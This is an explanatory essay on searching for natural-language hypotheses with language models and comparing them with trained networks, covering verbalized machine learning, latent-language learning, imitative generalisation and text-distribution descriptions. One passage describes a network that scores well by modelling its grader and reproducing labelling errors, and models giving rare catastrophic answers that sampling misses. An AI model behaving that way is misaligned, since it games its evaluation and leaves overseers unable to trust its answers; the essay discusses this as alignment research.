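# Searching for natural-language hypotheses with language models, and how the results compare with training a neural network

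## Learning a sentence instead of a network's weights

Supervised learning means learning to predict an output from an input using examples labeled with the right answer. The usual tool is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numerical weights. A training program measures the network's error on the examples, uses calculus to find a small change to each weight that would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats, a process called gradient descent. This produces a set of numbers that may predict very well but that nobody can understand by reading them. Another family of methods produces a sentence or a few pages of ordinary language that a person or a language model can apply to a new input to get a prediction.

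In *Verbalized Machine Learning*, Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024) generated a toy dataset of 100 points on a plane, in two separate clumps labelled class 1 and class 2. A small network would learn to classify the points by adjusting its weights until its dividing line fell in the gap between the clumps. Xiao and colleagues instead showed a language model, Llama-3 70B, ten points at a time and had it write down the pattern. After the first ten, it wrote, in effect, that points with x above zero belong to class 2 and points with x below zero to class 1, a rule that separates the two classes perfectly.

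### The propose-score-refine loop

A *hypothesis* is a text that says how outputs depend on inputs. If it is true or false of a single input, like "lies to the right of the vertical axis", it is also a *predicate*. The *proposer* is the language model that writes hypotheses after seeing some of the data. The *interpreter* applies a hypothesis to one input and returns a prediction. It could be another language model, a program, or a person following the instructions. The *score* is the number the search optimizes, usually the share of examples the interpreter predicts correctly. *Refinement* means showing the proposer the examples its hypothesis got wrong and asking for a rewrite.

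Put together, for a dataset D of pairs (x, y):

```
best = a first hypothesis from the proposer, given a few examples
repeat until the budget of calls runs out:
    errors = examples in D where interpreter(x, best) differs from y
    candidates = proposer(best, errors)
    for each Z in candidates:
        score(Z) = share of D where interpreter(x, Z) equals y
    best = the highest-scoring text so far
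return best
```

This search is gradient-free optimisation, meaning that the program takes no derivatives and improves a candidate only by trying alternatives. Xiao and colleagues write out the gradient that would otherwise be needed and find that one factor is a problem, the derivative of the interpreter's output with respect to the text. Text changes by whole tokens, so it can't be changed by the arbitrarily small amounts a derivative requires, and each step would also have to produce readable language. They judge the computation infeasible and instead ask a language model to write the next version of the text directly.

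Published methods vary these steps, and the differences affect the results. Xiao and colleagues' loop has no selection step. It accepts every rewrite, and they computed the training loss only for their logs. On the two clumps, the loop found the perfect boundary at step 1, but the proposer kept trying to improve it, and by step 80 the hypothesis had become a very deep decision tree. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) keeps a single best text and replaces it only when an evaluator prefers the new one. This at least guards against drifting away from a good answer, provided the evaluator can recognise it.

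The meaning of a natural-language hypothesis depends heavily on who or what interprets it. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) gives the example "Sam is a dragon". An English reader infers that Sam is dangerous, while a Chinese reader infers that Sam brings good fortune and a bountiful harvest. In a formal language, the same claim supports only conclusions that follow from what someone has explicitly written down about dragons, so the conclusions are exact but lack common sense. The accuracy of a natural-language hypothesis is therefore always relative to a particular interpreter, and the same words may score differently with another.

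Hypothesis search also differs from in-context learning, the most familiar way of using examples with a language model. In in-context learning, the user pastes examples into the prompt and asks for the next answer, and no rule is written down. *An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) distinguishes this few-shot prompting from following a given instruction and from inferring an instruction from examples. Hypothesis search needs the last two, because the proposer infers an instruction and the interpreter follows it.

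### Christiano's objective

Researchers had already searched over descriptions in this way in a 2017 experiment, but *Learning the prior* (paulfchristiano, 2020), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains more fully what such a search might be for. Christiano considers a dataset D of past cases, such as forecasting questions from the last few years with their outcomes, and a second set D* of questions about the coming years, which may look rather different. The standard approach fits a network to D and runs it on D*. Christiano objects that many networks fit D equally well, and that accidents of the training method determine which one you get. It might be the one with the smallest weights, or the one that gradient descent reaches most easily. None of these networks amounts to what a sensible person would believe after studying D.

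He proposed searching for a text Z, in the simplest version a few pages of background material, that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), with the sum running over every pair (x, y) in D.

Prior(Z) is the probability that a human reader gives Z before looking at any data, and f(y | x, Z) is the probability that the same reader would give to the true answer y for case x if they took Z as true. Nobody can ask a human about every case and every draft of Z, so in practice f is a network trained to imitate the human's answers. If the cases are independent given Z, then log Prior(Z) plus the sum of log f(y | x, Z) over D is, up to a constant, the log of the probability that the reader ought to give Z after updating on all of D by Bayes' rule. So the reader, who could never get through D, ends up with a text that reflects all of it without having to think about more than one case at a time.

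Z can also express uncertainty. Christiano's example is a text stating that R0, the number of people one infected person infects, is uniformly distributed between 2 and 3. When a commenter asked what keeps knowledge about the dataset out of f, Christiano answered that f only predicts what the human would say given Z, so a fact about the data can help only if it appears in Z.

Once the search has found a good Z, people use it to label a random sample of D*, and a second network learns to imitate those labels and then labels the rest of D*. Christiano and Beth Barnes later called this scheme *imitative generalisation*.

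### The husky on the snow

In a 2021 interview on the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP), Barnes explained the appeal with an example about dog photos. The training photos are labeled by breed, and every husky in them is standing on snow. In the new photos, some huskies are standing on grass. "A husky is a big, fluffy, wolf-like dog" and "a husky is an image with lots of white in it" both predict the training labels, so training doesn't particularly favor the first, and the network may misclassify the huskies on grass.

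Now let Z be a guidebook for labellers who know what dogs are but don't know the breeds. You search for the guidebook that lets them label the training photos correctly. A guidebook that tells them to look for snow would do just as well on those photos, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two definitions. To distinguish them, you also need Prior(Z), which you get by asking the labellers whether the guidebook is reasonable. People who know roughly what animals are will find the snow rule absurd.

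Suppose, for example, that a labeller with either guidebook gives the correct label 90% probability on each husky photo, and that labellers find the snow guidebook a thousand times less plausible. The sums over D are equal and the prior terms differ by log 1000, or about 6.9, so the sensible guidebook scores higher. Now suppose that snow is a slightly better cue in the training photos, because some of the dogs are half hidden, and that the snow guidebook raises the probability of the correct label to 95%. Each photo then adds about 0.054 in favour of the snow guidebook, which is ahead by the 128th husky. The human prior therefore decides between guidebooks that fit the data equally or almost equally well. A consistent quirk in a large dataset will outweigh it unless labellers' disbelief is far more extreme than a thousand to one, which it might be for a rule as silly as the snow one.

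Barnes was more worried about networks that do well in training by modelling the process that grades them. If the training data contain labelling mistakes, such a network will reproduce them, while a network that answers truthfully from a model of the world will be marked wrong. Ordinary training therefore favours the network that models the grading. Nobody can check how a network generalises from questions with known answers to questions without them, so she wanted that step to depend on human judgement about Z.

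ESRogs, a commenter on the original post, asked whether the scheme only moves the problem back a step, since a network still imitates the human labels at the end. Christiano replied that this network trains on a random sample of the very questions it will face, and that networks work well under those conditions. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that a model could still give a catastrophic answer so rarely that no sample would catch it. Christiano agreed that random sampling bounds only the average quality. He also agreed with another commenter that an image classifier built this way would remain open to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool it). The scheme therefore gives people something they can read at the point where the learner has to generalize from one kind of data to another, but it does not ensure safety.

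### Two demands, and reasons to doubt them

Christiano said a scheme like this would have to meet two conditions before anyone would choose it over ordinary training. Finding Z must be nearly as easy as fitting a network to D directly, and the scheme's predictions on new cases of the same kind as those in D must be at least as good as that network's. He was fairly relaxed about the first condition because he saw it as a concrete research problem, and people tend to solve those unless they are impossible. The second bothered him more, because a person who reads a few pages of Z may forecast worse than one who has spent years practising on D, let alone a network trained on all of it.

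In 2021, Barnes did not think they had anything in mind that would actually work. Searching over text is difficult because text offers no gradient to follow. Length is another problem, since a text holding everything a large network has learned would be a "giant wall" that no one could read. She suggested having AI systems debate what follows from Z, with each side citing only the passages it needs. The hardest problem is that text may be a poor way to represent what a network knows. On AXRP she said that writing out what AlphaFold, the protein-structure network, knows would be hopelessly inefficient to optimise, and that the human reader would have no idea what was going on. The core hard problem, she said, is to find a representation that is as easy to optimise as a big network and that a person can still engage with.

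The search also has a degenerate solution, the very short hypothesis *copy the output of this big neural network*. It fits the training set extremely well but explains nothing, so the human prior has to penalize it. The penalty has to be the right size, so that any text that extracts some real structure from the network scores higher than the instruction to copy it. Barnes thought this seemed doable but was very confused about how to set it up.

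In a later comment, Christiano moved towards the pessimists' view. He reasoned that a trained network's weights are already a compressed version of D and that Z has to do as well as that compression, so he expected the best Z to be about as large as the weights. He wrote that if the scheme must match ordinary training, "z has to look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". Barnes had described one such hybrid, in which Z is a network with written annotations on its parts and the search adjusts both together. This version of the proposal more or less merges with interpretability research, the effort to work out what a trained network's internals compute.

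I think the size argument is weaker than it looks for small problems and about as strong as it looks for large ones.

The description "looks like a wolf" can be four words long because the labeller already knows what a wolf looks like. A text only has to supply what its reader doesn't know, whereas a network trained from nothing must store everything in its weights. The text needed to distinguish dog breeds may be a page long, but for protein folding, where no reader knows much that would help, it may well be as large as the network.

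### What a pretrained language model changes

Blind search over text is hopeless because there are too many possible strings. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^80 strings of twenty words, nearly all of them gibberish. According to He and Chen, earlier symbolic systems had a related problem. Proposing explanations takes broad common sense, and writing that down by hand as rules took so much work that few projects got past toy domains.

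Christiano and Barnes both suggested a way around this. People could write hypotheses, or demonstrate how to modify one so that it fits better, and a model could learn to imitate them. A language model pretrained on human writing is fairly close to such an imitator, and nobody had to collect the demonstrations. Given ten labelled points, it produces sentences that a person might have written after seeing them. The search then compares a few dozen of these plausible candidates.

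A search that uses only scores, or only which of two candidates won, slows down exponentially as the space grows. Lee and colleagues argue that refining candidates with written criticism ("make sure the legs are connected to the body", for a drawing of a unicorn) partly makes up for the missing gradient by indicating what to change. Their proof that such feedback can remove the dependence on dimension relies on idealised assumptions, and they present it as motivation. They also say that textual feedback is not a literal gradient and sometimes contradicts itself. *You Live More Than Once* (2026) traces the idea of using written criticism this way through earlier methods, from OPRO, where a language model writes new prompts after seeing earlier trials, to ProTeGi and TextGrad, which call the criticisms "gradients".

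The drawback is that the search depends on which hypotheses the proposer tends to suggest. When Xiao and colleagues generated points from a quadratic curve, successful runs began with a straight line and switched to a quadratic after the line fit poorly. In one failed run, the proposer settled on a straight line at the first step and spent every later step adjusting its slope and intercept. It never suggested a quadratic, although the model was well able to produce one.

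### Three costs

Comparisons between these methods and neural networks go wrong most easily in the accounting, because "cheap" can refer to three different things.

*Sample efficiency* measures how few labelled examples a method needs to reach a given accuracy. It doesn't count language-model calls, which can increase while the number of examples stays the same. In the runs by Xiao and colleagues, each step took ten interpreter calls and one proposer call, so the 80 steps on the two clumps took 880 calls on the same 100 points, not counting any calls for testing. Their classification runs took around 16 minutes per pass through the data on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. A small conventional network would fit the 100 points on a laptop in seconds.

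Neither of the other two counts includes the language model's pretraining, which someone else has already done, yet much of the apparent efficiency comes from it. Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4o to fit a noisy sine wave. When they told it only that the task was regression, it ended up with a straight line. When they added one sentence saying that the data looked periodic, it found a good approximation that was far more accurate outside the training range than a neural network's. The same sentence helped Llama-3 much less. GPT-4o therefore beat the network with the help of a human hint and whatever it had learned about periodic functions in pretraining, neither of which the network had. It is often fairer to compare against a pretrained network that has been fine-tuned, meaning its weights are trained further on the task's examples, because both sides then start with knowledge that the dataset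 did not supply.

Xiao and colleagues used fewer than 200 training points per task, mostly with two-dimensional inputs, while Christiano had in mind datasets of perhaps billions of examples. A sentence can predict better than a network that has only a hundred points to learn from and still fall well short of Christiano's second demand.

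## Text as the only trainable part of a model

In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) built a small working version of the search that Christiano described in his post three years later. Without a large language model to start from, they trained two modest networks on thousands of tasks that came with written descriptions, and froze both. The system then learned each new task by choosing a sentence.

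The first network is the interpreter, f(x; η, w), where x is an input, w is a description and η is the network's weights. Training adjusts η until f predicts well on every described task when given that task's description. The second network is the proposer, q(w | examples), which learns from the same tasks to produce a description from the examples. When the examples are pictures, it is a captioning model.

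A new task then arrives with a handful of examples and no description. The system draws a fixed number of sentences from q, runs f on the examples with each one, and keeps the sentence with the lowest total loss:

w* = argmin Σ L(f(xⱼ; η, w), yⱼ), over the sampled sentences w.

It uses w* for every later input. There is no refinement, so the proposer never learns which of its sentences failed or why.

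### Shapes, spellings and buried treasure

In the image experiment, the system received four pictures that all fit a concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and predicted whether a fifth picture fit it too. Random guessing scores 50%. Andreas and colleagues used 9,000 tasks with descriptions for pretraining and 1,000 tasks for testing, and sampled ten sentences per task.

In the string-editing experiment, the system received five words before and after a hidden rule changed them, and had to apply the rule to a sixth. Pretraining used 3,000 tasks with descriptions written by crowd workers, and the search sampled 100 sentences. Copying the sixth word unchanged scores 18%.

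"Learning with Latent Language" compares its system with three networks that learn from the same tasks without choosing a sentence. The multitask network stores a list of numbers for each task instead of a description. The meta-learning network averages its representations of the examples and uses the result to handle the new input. The joint network does the same, but it is also trained to predict the descriptions during pretraining, and it doesn't use those predictions afterward.

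| Method | Shapes, test (%) | Shapes, new concepts only, validation (%) | String editing, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask | 59 | 49 | 50 |
| Meta-learning | 64 | 62 | 62 |
| Joint | 64 | 69 | 59 |
| Sentence search | 70 | 72 | 76 |

The joint network is the fairest comparison because it trained on the same descriptions but used them differently. On the 1,000 shape tests, it trails the search method by six points, about three standard errors by a rough calculation. On concepts absent from pretraining, the gap is three points over 500 tasks, which chance could easily produce. The 17-point gap on string editing is too large to attribute to chance.

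The third experiment used reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial what earns a reward, without labelled examples. An agent walks around a map and digs once for treasure. In each task, the treasure always lies at the same offset from a landmark, such as one square to the right of the triangle, but the agent isn't given the landmark or the offset. Pretraining used 250 tasks with human descriptions and expert routes, and testing used 50 new tasks.

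The proposer writes 100 plausible instructions without seeing any data. The agent tries each for ten episodes and keeps the one with the highest reward. Average reward stays low through those 1,000 episodes, then jumps above the multitask network's as soon as the agent commits to an instruction. An instruction such as "go to the spade" gives the agent something sensible to try, whereas a random change to a network's weights mostly produces aimless wandering. The reward still falls short of the maximum, and Andreas and colleagues suspect that the interpreter overfitted to its pretraining maps. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the weights then raises the reward further, so the text is no longer the only part being trained.

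### Supplying the true description

On shapes, giving the interpreter the true description raises test accuracy from 70% to 78%, so a perfect search would have gained eight points. The remaining 22 points of error come from the interpreter, which gets some pictures wrong even when given the true description.

On the validation tasks for string editing, the interpreter scored 75% with the crowd workers' descriptions, some of which were along the lines of "I have no idea", and 80% with sentences the system had selected. With a single sampled sentence, the system scored 66%, the same as the meta-learning network, so its whole lead over that network came from generating a hundred candidates and testing them.

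The hidden rules also had exact versions as regular expressions, a formal notation for text patterns, so Andreas and colleagues repeated the experiment with regular expressions in place of English. The system scored 76% when it guessed the expression and 88% when it was given the true one. When they replaced the learned interpreter with a program that executes regular expressions exactly, the score with guessed expressions rose 14 points to 90%.

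Two of their sample outputs show the problem. For a task that turns every *o* into *un*, the system found the right sentence, "change all o to u n", but then turned *regulation* into *regulatinun* instead of *regulatiunn*. For a task that turns a final consonant into *nl*, it chose "drop last two and add n l". Following that instruction would turn *initials* into *initianl*, but the network wrote the correct *initialnl*.

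The second case is a bigger problem for anyone who wants readable hypotheses. The network uses the words a little differently from an English speaker, so a person can read the hypothesis and still be wrong about what the network will do.

In *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019) doubted that the system needs a sentence at prediction time. They trained an image network to predict descriptions, which shapes its internal features, but used no language on new tasks, so their method doesn't produce a readable hypothesis. They report that it beat their baselines in two domains and used data more efficiently than sampling descriptions. The method resembles the joint network that helped Andreas and colleagues only a little, so it isn't clear how much of the gain in accuracy depends on basing the decision on a sentence.

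### Rewriting a paragraph from its errors

Andreas and colleagues' system can learn from four or five examples only because it was first trained on thousands of tasks with descriptions. Verbalized machine learning, Xiao and colleagues' method, skips that stage because a pretrained language model can already follow and write descriptions.

It also replaces the single round of sampling with repeated rewriting, which imitates gradient descent. The paragraph being rewritten corresponds to a network's weights, and the interpreter's predictions on a batch correspond to the forward pass. The proposer's rewrite corresponds to both the gradient and the update step.

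Methods that optimize text also borrow refinements from network training. Momentum carries part of the previous training step into the next one, and Xiao and colleagues imitate it by showing the proposer its last rewrite. *DLPO* (2025) adds a textual learning rate, which limits how many sentences one step can change, and textual dropout, which skips some edits at random to reduce overfitting.

Xiao and colleagues tried to imitate the mathematics more closely by splitting the update into separate calls for the loss, the criticism and the rewrite, but the results on a linear task were slightly worse than with one call. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes the comparison with gradients altogether.

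Xiao and colleagues published the log of a run on points from the line y = 3x + 4, with a little noise added. The starting text described the task only as regression (predicting a number), so Llama-3 70B guessed values near the input, such as 0.31 for an input of 0.26, where the right answer was 4.75. The errors below are mean squared errors on each step's ten points. The figure for step 2 comes from the logged predictions.

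| Step | Text in use | Error on the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "regression" only | 36.34 |
| 2 | y = 5.5x + 2.5 | 2.87 |
| 3 | y = 4.2x + 1.05 | 4.18 |
| 4 | y = 5.5x + 2.48 | 2.61 |
| 5 | y = 5.7x + 3.71 | 8.08 |
| 19 | y = 3.26x + 3.45 | 0.11 |
| 20 | y = 3.27x + 3.54 | 0.09 |

At step 2 the predictions were too high on average, and the proposer sensibly lowered the slope. But it also subtracted the average error from the intercept, which corrected the same mistake twice, and it gave that average as 1.45 when the average over the ten logged points is 0.76. At step 4, six of the ten predictions were too high, but the proposer wrote that they were generally too low and raised both the slope and the intercept, which tripled the error. The loop kept this change because it accepts every rewrite.

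By step 20 the text describes a line close to the true one, but its error on those last ten points is 0.087, compared with about 0.012 for the true line. Least squares, the textbook formula for fitting a line, would get an error of about 0.012 or less on the same points in one calculation.

The language model contributed the decision to use a straight line, which nobody had specified. That decision can also be wrong. On the quadratic data, the proposer first tried a straight line because it misread the examples. It wrote that inputs and outputs rose together, although the largest outputs went with the most negative inputs. The line had an error of 258 on the next batch.

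### Rules that fit in a sentence

Language helps most when the answer is a short rule that a person could state. In one task, each input was a list of four digits. Lists in class 0 had a zero only in the first position, and lists in class 1 had a zero only in the last. The proposer found half of the rule from the first batch and the rest a few steps later. The full rule was to predict 0 if the first element is 0, and otherwise to predict 1 if the last element is 0. It scored 100% on the test set, while in-context learning with all 100 training examples scored 87.5%. Xiao and colleagues expect that a neural network would do equally well on this task, so the advantage of the text is that people can read it.

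Prior knowledge is just as easy to add. In a task that involved classifying points from two concentric circles, a one-sentence hint that the boundary is a circle left the proposer only the centre and radius to adjust. Without the hint, accuracy swung widely early on, and the run ended with a decision tree (a nested list of if-then tests) that reached 95% accuracy, the same as in-context learning.

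The medical task used 100 X-rays for training and another 100 for testing, half of them showing pneumonia, with GPT-4o reading the images. The learned paragraph, which a doctor could check line by line, reached 74% accuracy on the test images. In-context learning with all 100 training images reached 48% in its best run out of five, no better than chance. Adding a sentence that told the model these were X-rays for identifying pneumonia improved both accuracy and speed of learning. It also changed the wording of the learned paragraph from generic remarks about "uniform texture" to medical terms such as "pneumatocele formation".

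The 74% is an improvement over GPT-4o's in-context learning, but Xiao and colleagues don't report results for an image network trained on the same X-rays, so we can't tell from their work how an ordinary classifier would compare.

### Arithmetic

A neural network was trained on the noisy sine wave, y = sin(x) + 2. Both language-model systems below were given a hint that the data was periodic.

| Method | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
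|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0073 | 0.584 |
| Llama-3 70B with the hint | 0.74 | 11.17 |
| Llama-3 70B with the hint and Python | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

Without Python, the network's error was about a hundred times smaller inside the range and nineteen times smaller outside it. With Python, the learned text was the exact formula, and the remaining error is about what rounding to two decimal places would produce. Llama-3 computes sine accurately only for inputs between roughly −2 and 2. Beyond that, the interpreter gets the wrong number from the right hypothesis, and the proposer then tries to fix a correct text. This is the same problem as with *regulatinun*, and an exact interpreter solves it too.

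Improving the interpreter's arithmetic doesn't make the proposer good at choosing numbers. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) found that language-model optimisers did worse on standard numerical test functions than established evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly mutate and select candidate solutions. It also found that the language-model optimisers' performance fell as the number of dimensions grew.

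Xiao and colleagues saw a similar decline on the two clumps of points. They added coordinates but kept the points on a plane, so the underlying problem hardly changed. Average accuracy over five runs was 87% with two coordinates and 56% with ten, and it fluctuated widely in between. Images have far more dimensions, but a vision model has an encoder for them. Here the language model had to find the pattern in raw lists of numbers.

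### Noisy updates

A single log can't show how much the result depended on luck. Xiao and colleagues ran the quadratic task five times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four runs ended with errors between 1.0 and 7.7, and the fifth ended at 644. In a failed X-ray run, the proposer described a two-layer neural network, without any values for the weights, instead of describing pneumonia. At the next step it recommended more layers.

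Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, reran the method with the same prompts and model, Llama-3 70B. Over 15 runs of linear regression, the test error ranged from 1.08 to 48.30. On a task where the label says whether a list of four integers contains a zero, accuracy ranged from 32% to 100%. They attribute this variation to the method accepting every rewrite.

To fix this, they compare the old text with the new one on the current batch. They always accept a rewrite that fits at least as well, and accept a worse one with a probability that falls as the fit gets worse. In their scoring for classification, a rewrite that gets one more example wrong is accepted about one time in nineteen. They run ten texts side by side and combine the predictions. A second version also weights each text by its fit to the last 40 examples and replaces weak texts with revised copies of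 strong ones.

The weighting matters on a parity task, where the label depends on whether four integers have an even sum. At least one of five independent runs of the original method always found the rule, but a simple vote among the five averaged 67.2% because votes from the wrong rules outnumbered those from the right one. The weighted version scored 100% on all three repetitions. On the quadratic, it cut the average error from 74.8 to 3.1.

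There is limited evidence that the accept-or-reject step helps on its own. With ten texts, removing the step lowered parity accuracy from 97.2% to 75.0%. But Zhang and colleagues also report that the unmodified ten-text version scored 90.6% on parity in the main comparison and 76% in a test of how many texts to keep. With so few repetitions, much of the 22-point difference could be noise. Both versions take about fifteen times as long as a single run, but Zhang and colleagues still recommend them for classification and rule discovery rather than for precise numerical prediction.

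### Newer models and real text

Most of these tasks are toy problems, but Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Errors to Rules*, applied the same kind of update to eight text-classification benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, ERGO, classifies 20 training examples at a time and shows the model its mistakes. It also shows the model its correct answers, so that new rules are less likely to break cases the prompt already handled. The model lists the pairs of labels it confused, writes rules to separate them, and rewrites the whole prompt, including any worked examples. ERGO then keeps whichever version scores best on separate validation data.

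TREC, a benchmark that sorts questions into six types, puts questions about companies and other organisations under "human beings", which nobody could guess from the label. In one run, a single misclassified question about a Japanese electronics company led the model to write this rule down, and the rule corrected the classification of more than 25 test questions. One sentence helped this much because it supplied the one fact that a capable reader would lack.

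ERGO averaged 90.0% on TREC, compared with 89.3% for a prompt with 20 varied examples and no learned rules. On CLINC150, which has 150 labels, ERGO scored 94.4% and the example prompt scored 93.0%. The example prompt did better on 20Newsgroups, with 70.8% against ERGO's 66.8%, because the errors there are spread over many overlapping topics and no short rule covers them. Both methods averaged 85.6% across all eight benchmarks.

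The rules also worked with a weaker interpreter. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 74.1% with the bare starting prompt, 82.4% with prompts it had refined itself, and 82.9% with prompts Sonnet had refined. Xiao and colleagues had found something similar on a small scale. Llama-3 gave nearly the same predictions from a linear formula after GPT-4o had rewritten it as a poem.

A vague text leaves much more to the interpreter. When the description mentioned only a linear relationship with a positive slope, Llama-3 used a slope of about 1. The prompt language also mattered. On the quadratic task, DeepSeek-V3's errors over five runs ranged from 1.6 to 357 with English prompts and from 43 to more than 70,000 with Chinese ones. ERGO's gains also depended on the model. With Gemma 3 27B as both proposer and interpreter, Cui and colleagues measured an improvement of 1.2 points over the starting prompt, too small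 to distinguish from zero.

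## Describing how two collections of text differ

The searches described so far look for a text that turns an input into an answer. The same kind of search can also describe how two collections of text differ, such as this year's customer complaints and last year's. The collection a text came from serves as its label, and a good hypothesis is true of texts in one collection more often than of texts in the other.

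Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, turned this into an optimisation problem. Call the piles D0 and D1, and let s be a description such as "is more positive". They define h(x1, x0) as 1 if people consider x1 to fit s better than x0 does, and 0 otherwise, with a majority vote among crowd workers deciding. The score is what they call classification accuracy:

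CA(s) = the average of h(x1, x0), with x1 drawn at random from D1 and x0 from D0.

A score of 1 means that s always picks out the text from D1, and a score of 0.5 is chance. In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues rewrite the problem in the same form as Christiano's objective, but with a flat prior. The ranking does not penalise an absurd description if it separates the two collections.

### Sixty guesses and 48,000 questions

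The proposer is GPT-3. It could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the prompt holds five texts from each pile, followed by the start of a sentence comparing group 1 with group 0, which GPT-3 completes. Without restrictions, GPT-3 tended to add a second claim about the other group, which nobody can check on a single text, so the program bans the word "group" and cuts the sentence off at the first comma or full stop.

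A sample of ten texts can easily mislead, especially when the piles overlap. Zhong and colleagues therefore fine-tune RoBERTa-Large, a pretrained language network, to predict which pile each text came from, and they favor the texts it classifies most confidently when choosing what to show GPT-3. They draw ten random sets from the most confident 5% of texts, ten from the most confident 20% and ten from all the texts. GPT-3 generates two completions for each set, giving 60 candidate descriptions.

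This method still needs a trained network. GPT-3 describes the differences only after RoBERTa has been trained, by ordinary gradient descent on the labels, to tell the two collections apart. The method therefore doesn't reduce the need for labelled examples.

The interpreter, which Zhong and colleagues call a verifier, replaces the crowd workers during the search. It is UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It reads one text from each pile and answers a question such as whether sentence A is more positive than sentence B. Let V(s, x1, x0) be 1 if it answers yes when x1 comes first. The estimate of h is then

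½ (V(s, x1, x0) − V(s, x0, x1) + 1).

If the verifier outputs "yes" in both orders, the pair contributes 0.5, so always outputting "yes" gives a description no advantage. The program scores each candidate description on 400 random pairs and returns the five with the highest averages.

Testing 60 candidates on 400 pairs in two orderings takes 48,000 verifier calls per problem, compared with 60 completions from the proposer. The search doesn't refine the candidates, so all of those calls go toward choosing among the first guesses.

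Neither the proposer nor the verifier was originally designed for its task, so Zhong and colleagues created training data. They collected 302 descriptions, such as "loves school" and "is written in first person", had GPT-3 write texts to fit them, and paid crowd workers to remove the texts that didn't fit. They fine-tuned the proposer to recover each description from five texts that fit it and five that didn't, and fine-tuned the verifier to distinguish texts that fit a description from those that didn't.

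### Agreement with human descriptions

The benchmark consists of 54 existing two-class datasets on subjects such as topic, grammar and political stance, each with at least one human-written description of the positive class. Zhong and colleagues rated each system's output by hand without knowing which system had written it. In the table, a task counts as a success if a description had the same or nearly the same meaning as a human one. The percentages for the untuned proposer with a verifier and for the top description alone are calculated from the counts.

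| Proposer | Verifier | Best of top five | Top description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 13B, untuned | No | 7% | 6% |
| GPT-3 13B, untuned | Yes | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-3 13B, fine-tuned | Yes | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-3 175B, fine-tuned | Yes | 76% | 59% |

A control that could only output the 302 training descriptions reached 19%, so the tuned models weren't just repeating them. The verifier clearly helped the untuned proposer. Zhong and colleagues didn't systematically test how much it adds after fine-tuning, though they saw it filter out descriptions that were unrelated or focused on a single text.

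The 76% figure is generous because it lets a person pick the best of five descriptions. But some accurate descriptions were also rated poorly, because the human descriptions they were compared with are sometimes wrong. For example, the SUBJ dataset is supposed to contrast subjective with objective sentences, and several research groups had used it to test that. The system described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced SUBJ and found that its creators had collected the sentences from those two sources. Both descriptions still got the benchmark's lowest rating, "unrelated", because they didn't match the human descriptions.

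In a second test, which used no human reference, Zhong and colleagues grouped sentences from Wikipedia into 64 clusters and picked ten at random. For each cluster, one of the researchers read 20 sentences and wrote a description, then chose the best of the system's five descriptions. Crowd workers applied both descriptions to pairs of sentences, one from the cluster and one from outside it. The system's descriptions scored 0.80 on average and the researcher's scored 0.77. This is better read as a tie, because the test covered only ten clusters and the researcher chose which of the system's descriptions to use.

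Neither result measures how well a description would predict the label of a new text. A description that matches the human one may still predict poorly, because the human description may itself be a poor predictor. Separating pairs is closer to prediction, but it lets the judge compare two texts instead of assessing one alone. If the described quality follows a bell curve of the same width inside and outside the cluster, a pairwise score of 0.80 corresponds to about 72% accuracy on single texts, with equal numbers from each side. Zhong and colleagues don't compare the descriptions with the RoBERTa network that had just learned to classify the same texts, since they wanted descriptions and used the network only to find good examples.

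### The spam filter and the links

The descriptions did prove useful for finding out what a network had learned. Zhong and colleagues ran the search on a popular dataset of spam text messages, and it returned the description that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". They then tested a RoBERTa-Large model that had been fine-tuned on that dataset and was 99% accurate on test messages of the same kind. They gave it ten of their own messages about research, each containing a link. The model classified all ten as spam, but as harmless once they removed the links.

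This is the husky on the snow again, with a real network, and one readable sentence told the researchers what to try.

However, a spam filter based on "has more hyperlinks" would have made the same mistake and thrown away the ten research messages. The search put the shortcut into words, but a person still had to recognise it as a shortcut, which is the job Christiano gave to the human prior. The case also shows a weakness in the verifier, which Zhong and colleagues say detects links less reliably than a simple program would. They credit the result here mostly to the much larger proposer.

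The search found another known shortcut in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must predict whether the second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. The system was given only the second sentences, and it reported that those in the contradiction class contain negative statements. Earlier researchers had already found that some models predict a contradiction whenever the second sentence contains "not" or "never", regardless of the first sentence.

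### Adding a goal

Two real collections usually differ in many ways, and most of the differences are uninteresting. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the proposer both the texts and a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They call this task D5.

D5 also changes the score. A hypothesis is now a predicate such as "mentions feelings of paranoia", which readers judge on single texts instead of pairs. Let T(h, x) be how certain people are, from 0 to 1, that predicate h is true of text x, averaged over three crowd workers. The validity of h is

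V(h) = average of T(h, x) over corpus A − average of T(h, x) over corpus B.

If 30% of the reports on drug A mention paranoia and 14% of those on drug B do, the validity is 0.16.

The program splits each corpus in half. The search uses only the exploration half, and people compute V on the validation half, so a chance fit to the texts the proposer read does not raise a predicate's V. During the search, a fine-tuned Flan-T5 model replaces the crowd workers and produces an estimate, V′, for each of 60 candidates. The program then uses a t-test to calculate how likely a gap that large would be if the corpora didn't differ, and discards any candidate for which this probability is above one in a thousand.

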